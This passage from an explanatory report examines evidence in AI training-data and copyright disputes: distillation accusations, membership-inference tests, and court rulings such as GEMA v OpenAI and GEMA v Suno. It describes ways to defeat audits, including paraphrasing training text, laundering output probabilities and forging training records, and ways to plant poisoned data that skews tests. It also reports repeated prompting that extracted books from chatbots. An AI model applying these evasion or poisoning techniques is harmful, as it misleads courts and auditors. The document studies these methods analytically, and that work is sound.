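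American officials have made broader claims with less public evidence. In July, shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers objected to the lack of evidence. Anthropic's September report does not repeat the claim about Fable. According to the report, most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, a different Claude model, while Zhipu tried to distill Fable and gave up.

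On 8 September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of those companies' development strategy. Counting exchanges can't establish that, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the figures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation. Testing the claim would require comparing a model trained with the American models' answers to one trained without them, which only the accused companies could easily do.

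In February, OpenAI also complained to a congressional committee about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In July, its president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation to make Kimi K3, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. But on 30 September the company accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

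### The replies, and a test that could settle more

The three companies accused in February had not responded when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce did respond to the Kimi K3 accusation, in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said that the charges "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for the accusation to be plausible. In September it called distillation a common and neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*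 (Chen and Li, 2026).

The argument from timing is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched to a new model within a day. The complaint about missing evidence is stronger against Kratsios, who published none, than against Anthropic, which published a good deal, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accuses, and in its February post it used the accusations to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

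Even if every log is accurate, account records mainly show that somebody collected the answers and took steps to hide it. This is stronger evidence of purpose than most accusations about training data have, but it does less to show that a particular model was trained on the answers. Anthropic states that Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not publish its basis for this claim.

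Anthropic could test this on Kimi K3, because Moonshot released its weights. Claude samples its answers, so a suspect account could have received many different answers to the same prompt. For each logged prompt, Anthropic could generate 99 more answers with the same model and settings, then rank all 100 by their probability under Kimi K3. If Moonshot had never trained on the answer that was sent, that answer would rank first only 1% of the time. Over thousands of prompts, even a slight tendency for the sent answers to rank higher would be very strong evidence that Moonshot trained on them.

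Anthropic's two reports describe no such test. If a test found no preference, the result would also be hard to interpret, since Moonshot might have rewritten the answers before using them. Finding a preference would not show how Moonshot got the transcripts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought some of its Claude transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that logged their own users' conversations.

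## Can the evidence be faked, and can it show intent?

Researchers usually evaluate these tests on models that nobody has tried to disguise. In a lawsuit, the developer wants the test to find nothing, and the data's owner wants it to find a match. Either may be able to influence the result, and so may someone outside the dispute.

### What a developer can hide

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, treat a copyright dispute as a game with three players. The prosecutor has a disputed text and can query the model for its outputs and probabilities. The accused developer may have reworded the text before training on it. The judge never sees the training data and must set a threshold above which a membership score counts as proof.

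To find out whether rewording defeats the tests, they built a paraphrasing program called SAGE. It leaves headings, citations, code and identifiers as they are, and has a language model write three versions of each prose section. It keeps the version that scores highest on

similarity in meaning − similarity in wording

A harsher variant, SAGE-R, also removes the headings and blanks out names, numbers and dates. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on either the original texts or the paraphrases, then ran eight membership tests using the originals. The table averages their results over five sources, including Wikipedia and arXiv.

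| Text used in training | AUC, average of eight tests | AUC, reference ratio | Caught by the reference ratio at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.88 | 17% |
| SAGE paraphrase | 0.58 | 0.71 | 6% |
| SAGE-R paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.60 | 2% |

These figures come from fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, the tests reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 despite the paraphrasing. They argue that this isn't enough for a court, because paraphrasing shifts the scores and the judge can't know where to set the threshold.

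The evidence that the model still learned the content is weaker. AI judges graded the models' answers to 325 questions. The average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals and 52.8 after training on the SAGE paraphrases. Paraphrasing therefore didn't lower the score, but training on the originals had raised it by only 1.7 points, so the questions barely measured what a model gains from the texts.

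The value of Tarn Valve's manual lies largely in figures such as 41 newton-metres, which SAGE is meant to preserve and SAGE-R deletes. A developer that used SAGE-R would hide the manual better, but its model would learn less from it. Finding a paraphrased manual in the corpus would not prove that the developer meant to hide it, since some developers have models rewrite web pages simply to get cleaner prose.

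A developer can also change what the tester sees without changing the training data. According to Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, developers have told courts that safeguards such as output filters prevent their models from reciting books. But a filter doesn't remove anything from the weights. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, could still leak memorised code in slightly altered form.

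Planted markers are vulnerable too. *Logit Laundering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer can adjust a small model's output probabilities so that tests for one family of markers, watermarked paraphrases, are no longer statistically significant. The p-values rose 513-fold on average, enough to raise a p-value of 0.0001 to about 0.05. The models still contained much more information about the copyrighted books than they had before training on them. But the method doesn't change the weights, so it would not affect tests by an expert who could run the weights directly. Tarn's lawyers should therefore ask a court for the weights, not just for probabilities from the developer's own service.

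### A training record without the document

If a court orders the developer to produce its training records, it might produce false ones. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain how a false record could pass a check. Models learn from batches of examples, and each step applies the average of the adjustments that the examples call for:

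new weights = old weights − step size × average adjustment for the batch

Two different batches can call for almost the same average adjustment. A developer could therefore look for a batch that doesn't contain the manual but has nearly the same effect as the real one, and enter it in the record. A verifier who repeats the step will accept it if

distance between the recorded and the recomputed weights ≤ ε

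where ε is the verifier's tolerance for rounding differences. Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a Lego castle with borrowed bricks. When a friend wants a brick back, you paint another one to match it and say that you never used the friend's. They conclude that nobody can prove a text's absence from the weights or from one record of the training steps, and that a developer would need to use a procedure designed for outside audit.

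Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, turned the idea into a defence against membership tests. Their "proof of repudiation" is a forged record showing that the same model, to within a small error, could have been trained without the disputed example. They could produce one for at least 98.8% of examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They could not produce one for examples that were very unlike the rest.

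These forgeries work only if the verifier tolerates their errors. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared those errors with the noise from honestly repeating a training step. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest error from honest repetition at two common levels of numerical precision. With bfloat16, a coarser number format widely used for large models, it was still about 100 times as large. A verifier who had measured the noise would reject such a record.

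The developer would want to remove only one manual, not a whole batch, which can make the forgery harder for Tarn to detect. When Suliman and colleagues replaced one example in a batch of 100 under bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise from honest training. The error varied with the example and the stage of training, and was smallest where the model already predicted the example well. The developer would also have to succeed at every training step in which the text appears, so a document repeated in the corpus is harder to erase from the record.

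A very strict verifier might reject an honest developer. On one small network, repeating a step on the same chip gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, while a different chip gave errors of up to 10⁻⁶. Allowing no error would remove the need to choose a threshold, but only if the verifier could reproduce the original calculation exactly. For that case, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given step. Every checkpoint sampled for the paper met these conditions, and Baluta has presented the work in a talk as a way to settle copyright disputes.

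Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare a suitable replacement is. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of possible examples that would match a given adjustment to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in an example and r is the number of directions in which changing the example hardly changes its effect. With d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 10⁻⁸, before multiplying by a constant. A forger can search for replacements deliberately, but Dixit and colleagues argue that they will usually look so odd that an auditor could notice them. Their theorem covers data that varies continuously. Text is made of separate tokens, so the result doesn't directly show how hard it would be to replace a document.

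Suliman and colleagues' largest network had under 6 million parameters, so the balance between forgery and noise could differ for a commercial model. Even a perfect forgery would show only that the developer *could* have trained the model without the manual. If the chatbot recites page after page of the manual, a record containing no version of those pages would be hard to believe.

### What an accuser or a stranger can plant

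Planted text can also make an innocent developer look guilty. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, imagine a disgruntled author who puts text on the web for a developer's crawler to collect. The text isn't a copy of the author's novel under any definition the two sides have agreed on, but training on it raises the novel's membership score. Training on an altered version of the novel can also leave the score low, even if that version still counts as a copy.

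They tried both on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 Wikipedia passages and 500 test passages. They planted ten texts for each unused passage that they wanted the tests to flag, and altered one copy of each used passage that they wanted the tests to miss. In one experiment, two texts counted as versions of each other if they shared any run of seven tokens. The AUC of the reference ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.09, so the test nearly always ranked unused passages above used ones.

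Pooling evidence across passages, as dataset inference does, did not help. Before the poisoning, the test gave a p-value of 0.007 for the used passages and 0.95 for the unused ones. Afterwards it gave 0.999 for the used passages and below 0.001 for the unused ones, so it pointed strongly to the wrong answer for both.

Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that a better test is easier to turn against its user. If "advantage" means how much better a test does than guessing, then

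advantage on clean data + advantage on poisoned data ≤ δ

where δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the texts they stand in for. With perfect imitation δ is zero, so a test that does well on clean data must do correspondingly worse than guessing on poisoned data.

The researchers did not test pretraining, where ten planted texts would have much less effect. Making a test miss a document that the developer used is harder than creating a false accusation, because somebody has to alter the copies that the developer collects rather than just add text.

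Random canaries and verbatim extraction, which Zhang and colleagues prefer to ordinary membership tests, don't protect against the simplest trick, publishing the document itself. If an employee of Tarn quietly posted the manual on a public website and a crawler collected it, any test that detected the manual would be correct, but Tarn's account of how the developer got it would be false.

Often nobody was trying to influence anything. A distributor posts a manual for its customers, an archive mirrors the page, and the manual reaches a corpus without any action by Tarn or any particular decision by the developer. For news stories, Liu, Liu and colleagues measured how much such copies reduce the value of a positive test, using the

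likelihood ratio = true-positive rate / false-positive rate

If no near-copies of a story had been in training, a positive result was about 62 times as likely for a story the model had trained on as for one it hadn't. With near-copies in training, a positive result was equally likely in both cases, so it was not evidence that the model had trained on the exact story.

When the threshold was raised until near-copies no longer caused many false flags, one version of the test caught only 17% of the used stories that had near-copies in the corpus and practically none of the others. A tester can instead train comparison models on the near-copies, but has to find them first. With eight near-copies in the corpus, the test wrongly flagged 70% of unused texts when the tester knew of only one near-copy, and about 6% when the tester knew of four. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend inspecting the training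 data, or using access logs or developer-signed lists of data, to identify the exact source.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an inspection has found the manual in the corpus. The table shows the evidence to expect under each of four explanations of how it got there.

| | Ordinary crawling | Deliberate use by the developer | Planting by an outsider | Tampering by an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
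| Copies | Roughly as many as were online, minus those that filters removed | Possibly more than were ever online | Often many, perhaps with small variations | Any number, with no matching web pages |
| Dates | Follow publication and reposting | The developer may have the file before any public copy exists | A burst of uploads | The data changes after the developer has assembled it |
| Spread across sites | Sites with their own reasons to carry the text | A single download, purchase or private source | Sites or accounts with a common owner | None |
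| Trigger | None | None, except for fingerprinting | Possible | Possible |
| Developer's records | A crawler log with the page's address | Invoices, instructions or messages about the file | The same crawler log as for ordinary crawling | An edit that nobody approved |

A developer's records are identical whether it crawled ordinary data or data that an outsider planted, so telling the two apart requires evidence about the outsider. Even a coordinated pattern of uploads may have a purpose other than poisoning a model, as with China's scripted news articles.

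Copy counts can also mislead. A corpus may contain more copies of a file than the web did because the developer repeated it on purpose, or because software collected the same page in several crawls. A developer may also choose a collection deliberately without caring what is in it. For example, Meta decided to use Books3, but that doesn't mean anyone there specifically chose *Killer Instinct*.

The contractor's single upload is consistent with ordinary crawling in every row of the table. It is also consistent with a half-hearted attempt at planting, so the table can't rule that out, but nothing in it suggests that he tried.

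### A strong result that leaves intent open

A likelihood ratio also shows how far a test result should change the odds between two explanations:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result under A / chance of the result under B)

Imagine that the chatbot recites ten pages of the manual with retrieval switched off. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of such a recitation | Probability after the test |
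|---|---|---|---|
| The manual was not in the corpus in any form | 90% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| It was, and the contractor posted it for ordinary reasons | 8% | 50% | about 80% |
| It was, and he posted it to influence the model | 2% | 50% | about 20% |

The likelihood ratio for whether the manual was in the corpus is 50% / 0.01%, or 5,000, which is overwhelming evidence that it was. The ratio between the two motives is 50% / 50%, or 1, so the test leaves the odds unchanged at four to one in favour of an ordinary reason.

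The recitation ruled out absence and made both remaining explanations ten times as probable. Tarn's lawyers could truthfully say that the probability of planting rose from 2% to 20%, but the test did not change how probable planting was relative to the innocent explanation.

Suppose an investigator learns that the contractor uploaded the manual to 30 websites in one weekend, and that the chance he would do this is 40% if he wanted to influence a model and 2% if he didn't. The ratio is 20, so the odds go from four to one against planting to five to one in favour. This evidence comes from the contractor's conduct, not from the model's output. If the 30 copies had also made the model more likely to recite the manual, the recitation would slightly favour planting, but an investigator who already knew about the copies shouldn't count them twice.

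Weinberg gives a simulated likelihood ratio of 73 to 1 for one configuration of SIGIL's hidden markers and considers the system suitable for forensic use. Even if that ratio held for real models, it would only help a court decide whether a model was trained on the marked text, not why the text was in the training data.

### The sabotage claim at ByteDance

The best-known public accusation of tampering by an insider rests on the accusing company's own account. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, it accused the intern of maliciously interfering with the training tasks of a research project.

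Online rumours greatly exaggerated the incident. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts the damage at $10 million in its headline. According to Marketing-Interactive, ByteDance denied that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors. When it sued the former intern in Beijing that November, it asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance said the interference did not affect its official projects (TechNode, 2024).

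The intern allegedly tampered with code, and there is no sign that this involved training data, so the case is not an example of data poisoning. Wang and Jin, writing for the Shanghai news site Shine, describe an internal memo of 5 November alleging that he altered code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. A search of the training corpus would have found nothing, because the accusation involves no planted text.

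It does show where evidence of intent comes from. The memo identifies a person, a two-month period and a grievance, none of which a test on the finished model could have revealed. Such a test might have shown that training had gone wrong, but an accidental bug could also have caused that. If the accusation had been about data, the equivalent records would have been the files' edit history and a list of who could change them.

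The memo is also the accuser's version of events. To check it, a court would need the code history and log-in records themselves, and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

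## How do courts weigh the evidence?

In most of the copyright cases decided so far, the developer did not deny training on the disputed works, so in one respect judges have had an easier task than they would with Tarn Valve. The parties have argued about whether the model retained the works and whether the law treats a retained work as a copy.

### Lyrics from a song title

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in its favour on 11 November 2025. According to the official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT a song's title and asked for the lyrics, then for the chorus and the first two verses. They used GPT-4 and custom chatbots based on GPT-4o, without web search.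 The answers contained mistakes, but the judges found the lyrics clearly recognisable.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and by telling the custom chatbots that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. It also argued that nearly all the answers differed from the original lyrics and were therefore new text generated by the model rather than reproductions.

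OpenAI submitted a 13-part riddle to show that a user can make a chatbot say anything. One part asks for another word for "without breath", and another part asks for six times six. Together, the answers form two lines from the song "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad". The judges thought that this example helped GEMA, whose few simple questions were very different. The riddle's clues lead the model to almost every word, while a model given only a song's title has to produce the lyrics itself.

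A song title also reveals far less than the 50 tokens that researchers usually supply, so this was good evidence of memorisation. Some of the matches were short, however. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, criticises the court for relying on fragments such as a 25-word chorus, when researchers usually require about 37 words. On the general question of chance, the judges said that the lyrics were too long and complex for coincidence. Testing a few songs released after the models' training ended would have been a useful control, although it is hard to believe that a chatbot could guess a whole verse from a title.

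The judges did not have to work out where the lyrics came from, because OpenAI accepted that they were in its training data.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026). In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected the appeal to depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. The appeal was still pending on 19 August 2026, when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI*, a note on GEMA's second case.

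### A tune from the lyrics

That case concerned Suno, a service that generates songs. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on recordings of the six works at issue, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". It had taken the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloading.

The prompts supplied much more of the original songs than they had in the OpenAI case. According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as disco. The evidence of memorisation was therefore the music rather than the lyrics, because the prompts did not specify a melody, harmony or rhythm.

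GEMA entered the same prompt 4 times for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so there should have been 352 recordings for "Atemlos". Suppose Suno came close to the original tune only 1% of the time. The chance of getting at least one such recording would still be

1 − 0.99³⁵² ≈ 97%

GEMA said that its other attempts also produced infringing songs and that it had submitted the clearest examples. A clear example can prove memorisation even if it is rare, since a model that had not trained on the song would be very unlikely to compose the same tune in 352 attempts. But tunes are short and the lyrics constrain the rhythm, so a partial match is more likely to occur by chance in music than in prose. GEMA's evidence would have been stronger if it had submitted all 352 recordings, along with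 the results of the same procedure on songs that Suno had never trained on.

Suno argued that its outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts, the law firm CMS reports. The Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA on 31 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held that the model had memorised the songs and reproduced them in response to relatively simple prompts. It ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in the model's parameters in Germany. RAUE (2026), which represented GEMA, said on the day of the ruling that the judgment was not yet final.

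### Are the weights a copy?

Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with a device. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges held that a model's weights meet this definition if the model has memorised the work. They compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy of a song even though it discards part of the sound. OpenAI argued that nobody can point to a set of numbers in the model that represents the lyrics. The judges answered that this isn't necessary, because the information in some image files is also scattered.

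The judges also wrote that a work stored in a model counts as a copy even if extracting it requires special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. They did not need this point to decide the case, because ChatGPT had produced the lyrics easily. If other courts adopt it, a passage that no user could realistically obtain might still count as a copy.

EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining (computer analysis to find patterns) unless the owner has opted out. The judges held that this exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a corpus, but not copies that remain in the model. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judges saw no need to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, where a Hungarian case, C-250/25, was already pending.

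A London court had reached the opposite result a week earlier, when the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to Lemley and Cooper, the court ruled that the model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's images. The judge, Joanna Smith, reasoned that an infringing copy must have contained the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's pictures. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

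The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union magazine, says that the Suno ruling directly contradicts the London one. The courts took different legal approaches, but they also had different evidence. During the London trial, Getty dropped its claim about the model's outputs, so Smith did not decide what follows when a model reproduces a protected work almost exactly. Such outputs were central to both of GEMA's cases.

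Whether a model's weights are themselves a copy matters partly because a company can train a model in one country and store it in another. If the weights are a copy, a court can rule on the model wherever the company stores it. Getty had dropped its claim about training, which took place outside the UK. Suno trained its model in the United States but stored it on servers in Germany for German users.

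American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised, according to Lemley and Cooper. The courts have generally rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. An American author would therefore need evidence about their own book.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, because the work is in the weights whether or not anyone extracts it. Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will look at how the model behaves, and will find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. Cooper co-wrote both papers, and the second is mainly a forecast. He and Lemley call the result they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz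 v. Anthropic*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.

The two positions lead to the same conclusion for many books. Under either one, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but no copy of *Killer Instinct*.

Courts differ on books that take effort to extract. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Ahmed and colleagues extracted *Harry Potter* from commercial chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro simply complied, at a cost of $2.44, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 took 5,179. A court that asks whether extraction is straightforward has to decide whether 258 attempts are too many, given that software can make them automatically. Its answer could also change if the developer added a filter or somebody found a better prompt, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

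### Twenty-four instances in 20 million conversations

When the *New York Times* showed GPT-4 continuing its articles, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles, and that regurgitation was a rare bug. These points are more relevant to how often ordinary readers get articles from ChatGPT than to whether the model had memorised them.

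The dispute about frequency now has a number attached. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to decide the case without a trial. According to Rijo's account of the motions, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations that the company had handed over, and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation:

24 / 20,000,000 = 0.00012%

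The figure is a share of conversations, most of which presumably had nothing to do with the news, so it doesn't measure the share of articles that the model has memorised. It would fall if people used ChatGPT more for recipes. Although the share is small, a billion conversations would contain 1,200 instances at the same rate.

The publishers' own experts found similar rates, from 0.00011% for the *Times* down to 0.000002% for *The Intercept*. The last figure can't be a share of the same 20 million conversations, because that would be 0.4 of an instance. The experts may have counted individual messages or something else, so the percentages may not be closely comparable. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words, so these were not whole articles.

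Another test used prompts about 710 of the disputed works and produced no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. This result is more informative than the rate for all conversations because every prompt concerned a work in the lawsuit. It suggests that those prompts rarely or never make the model reproduce the text, though other prompts might.

The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts to models and configurations that ChatGPT's ordinary users don't have, including some that OpenAI never released. They got partial regurgitation of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each. These percentages measure how much of the publishers' material the experts could extract, so they do not correct the 0.00012% figure. They are also consistent with a large amount of memorisation, because nearly 20 million of the publishers' works were at issue at one stage,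 and 1% of that is 200,000.

The low rate of copying in real conversations helps a judge decide whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper for its readers, which affects the American defence of fair use. It has little bearing on whether the weights contain a particular article. The experts' prompts are better evidence of that, even if no reader would ever type them.

### When the owner has no output to show

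In two American rulings from June 2025, judges found that the training at issue was fair use. The authors in these cases either couldn't produce text recited by the model or didn't rely on it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Claude had memorised the authors' books, but the authors did not allege that any user had received an infringing copy. Anthropic had placed filters between the model and its users, and Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' remaining claims, which concerned pirated copies of the books.

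In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria relied on tests in which even prompts designed to make Llama regurgitate its training data produced no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Later tests of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* agree with this result, but a different author suing over the same family of models could have had much stronger evidence. Lemley and Cooper also note that Chhabria stressed how little the plaintiffs had shown about harm to the market for their books.

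A Delhi judge reached a similar result in July 2026. ANI, an Indian news agency, had asked for an interim order to stop OpenAI using its stories. Srivastava reports in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news* that the judge, Amit Bansal, refused. Bansal ruled that using the stories for training was fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law, and that ANI had not satisfied him that ChatGPT had memorised or regurgitated its work. ChatGPT had also produced answers by looking up ANI's stories on the web, but he found that those answers were not substantially similar to the originals.

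*Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling in ANI's case against OpenAI as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. The ruling was preliminary and decided whether ANI's case was strong enough to justify an order before trial. Better evidence could change the outcome. ANI has appealed, arguing that the judge applied the wrong legal standard, and on 15 September the Delhi High Court asked OpenAI to respond (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026).

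Retrieval also creates a risk for owners who do have outputs to show, because a system can reproduce text it has retrieved without having been trained on it. CNN sued the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 works. Rijo reports that CNN's complaint describes a browser assistant reproducing text from a paywalled article that was open on the screen. That output may well support a claim about the product, but it doesn't show that a model was trained on the article.

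### Who has to prove what?

An owner who sues normally has to prove that the developer used the work. In an American civil case, the owner must show that this is more likely than not. A German judge must be convinced, which is a higher standard but does not require absolute certainty.

GEMA asked the Munich court to presume that a model contains lyrics if they were used to train it and appear in its answers, because the owner cannot see what happens in between. OpenAI denied that experience supports such a presumption, and said it had already explained how its models work. The judges found that the answers themselves proved memorisation, so they did not need the presumption. OpenAI also claimed that the owners had consented by letting the lyrics appear freely online, and the judges held that OpenAI had to prove the lyrics were freely available.

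None of this would help Tarn much if the developer denied having the manual. Some European politicians want to shift the burden of proof to the developer in such cases. Under a bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025, courts would presume that a developer had used a protected work if some sign, such as the system's output, made this plausible, unless the developer proved otherwise. In the European Parliament, a report drafted by the German member Axel Voss calls for a presumption of use against developers that do not meet their transparency duties. Such reports ask the European Commission to propose legislation but do not change the law themselves.

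Such a rule would be fairest where a developer has good records and refuses to open them. It would be harsher on one that kept poor records, because even an honest company would find it difficult to prove that a document was absent from trillions of tokens. Much would also depend on what counts as a plausible sign. A recited page of the manual surely should count, but the figure of 41 newton-metres probably shouldn't.

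Owners might also offer a membership-inference score as a sign that their data was used, but none of the rulings above relied on one. The Munich judges came closest in the OpenAI case. They wrote that if the training data is unknown, researchers can look at how confident a model is in an output, because confidence is high for memorised text. The judges did not use this method, and their description does not mention that a model is also confident about predictable text.

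Such a score might add little. At the 3.8% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate that Banaei and colleagues measured, a positive result is 3.8 times as likely for a used document as for an unused one. To make use more likely than not, the other evidence would already have to put its probability at

1 / (1 + 3.8) ≈ 21%

or higher. For a judge who wanted to be 95% sure, it would have to be about 83%. In practice a court would not know the test's error rates on a commercial model, or whether the developer had paraphrased the text.

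None of these rulings dealt with data poisoning either. ByteDance's lawsuit against its former intern is about sabotage of code rather than training data. The copyright cases would be only a partial guide to a court judging Tarn's accusation against its contractor, because Tarn would have to prove what the contractor meant to do, while GEMA could win without showing why anybody had put its lyrics in the corpus.
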